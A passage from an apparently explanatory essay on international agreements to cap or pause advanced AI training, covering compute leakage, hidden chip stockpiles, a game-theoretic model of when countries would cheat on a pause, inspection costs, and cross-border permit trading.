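If the main countries that train advanced AI adopted the same cap, developers would have fewer places to go to avoid it. For example, if the countries willing to join would otherwise take 8 of the 10 leaked units, their joining would cut leakage from 25% to 5%. Lancieri expects governments to push for clubs of countries with similar interests, but thinks conflicting interests and high stakes will also push countries towards isolation. A club without China would still face competition from the rival that most worries American policymakers.

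The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement that included China could delay stronger AI by years and perhaps decades. The agreement would have to cover "dark compute", computing power that inspectors don't know about. Countries would also keep accumulating chips that they weren't using to develop stronger AI. If the agreement collapsed, they could switch those chips to AI research all at once, and progress could be extremely fast. The group has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to discourage anyone from breaking the agreement.

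Growing stocks of chips also make cheating easier over time. In Gan's model, two countries pause together, with the follower six months behind. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it waits a year, it has more chips and needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7. The leader then has about half as long to detect the cheating and restart its own programme, even though the gap in capability is the same.

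Gan then asks when both countries would choose to keep the agreement. In an invented example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without a timely response gets 3.2, and one that gets caught in time goes back to 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if the probability of being caught in time, P, satisfies

3.2 × (1 − P) + 1.0 × P ≤ 2.5,

so P has to be at least 32%. The less time inspectors have, the more each country must spend on inspections to reach this figure. Neither country will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing together instead of racing. With Gan's assumed inspection costs, the agreement needs at least 6.9 months in which to catch a cheat, and the follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months.

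If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last until at least month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, but neither country would sign it if they cost twice as much. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research would extend the agreement to month 25.5, because pausing together would then be safer and so worth more to each.

These dates depend heavily on the invented payoffs. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the example with those from the main scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than start racing again, and the follower knows it. A 32% chance of being caught also means that a country that cheated would have a 68% chance of succeeding, which probably wouldn't reassure either government.

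A cap on training that lets countries keep buying chips has the same weakness as a pause. The agreement could also limit the total number of chips, or tighten inspections every year. Dean and Larsen's reports on how companies use their compute might make inspections cheaper, but inspectors would have to detect cheating by governments rather than companies.

If the United States and China shared a cap and allowed trading between them, a Chinese developer might offer an American one a good price for 100 permits. Both companies would gain, but the American government would still have reason to forbid the sale. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months without copying anything, compared with 12 months in the main case, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Rival governments would therefore probably insist on a fixed limit for each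 country and allow only domestic trading. That would give up the savings from trading between countries, and neither government could exceed its limit by buying permits from the other country.
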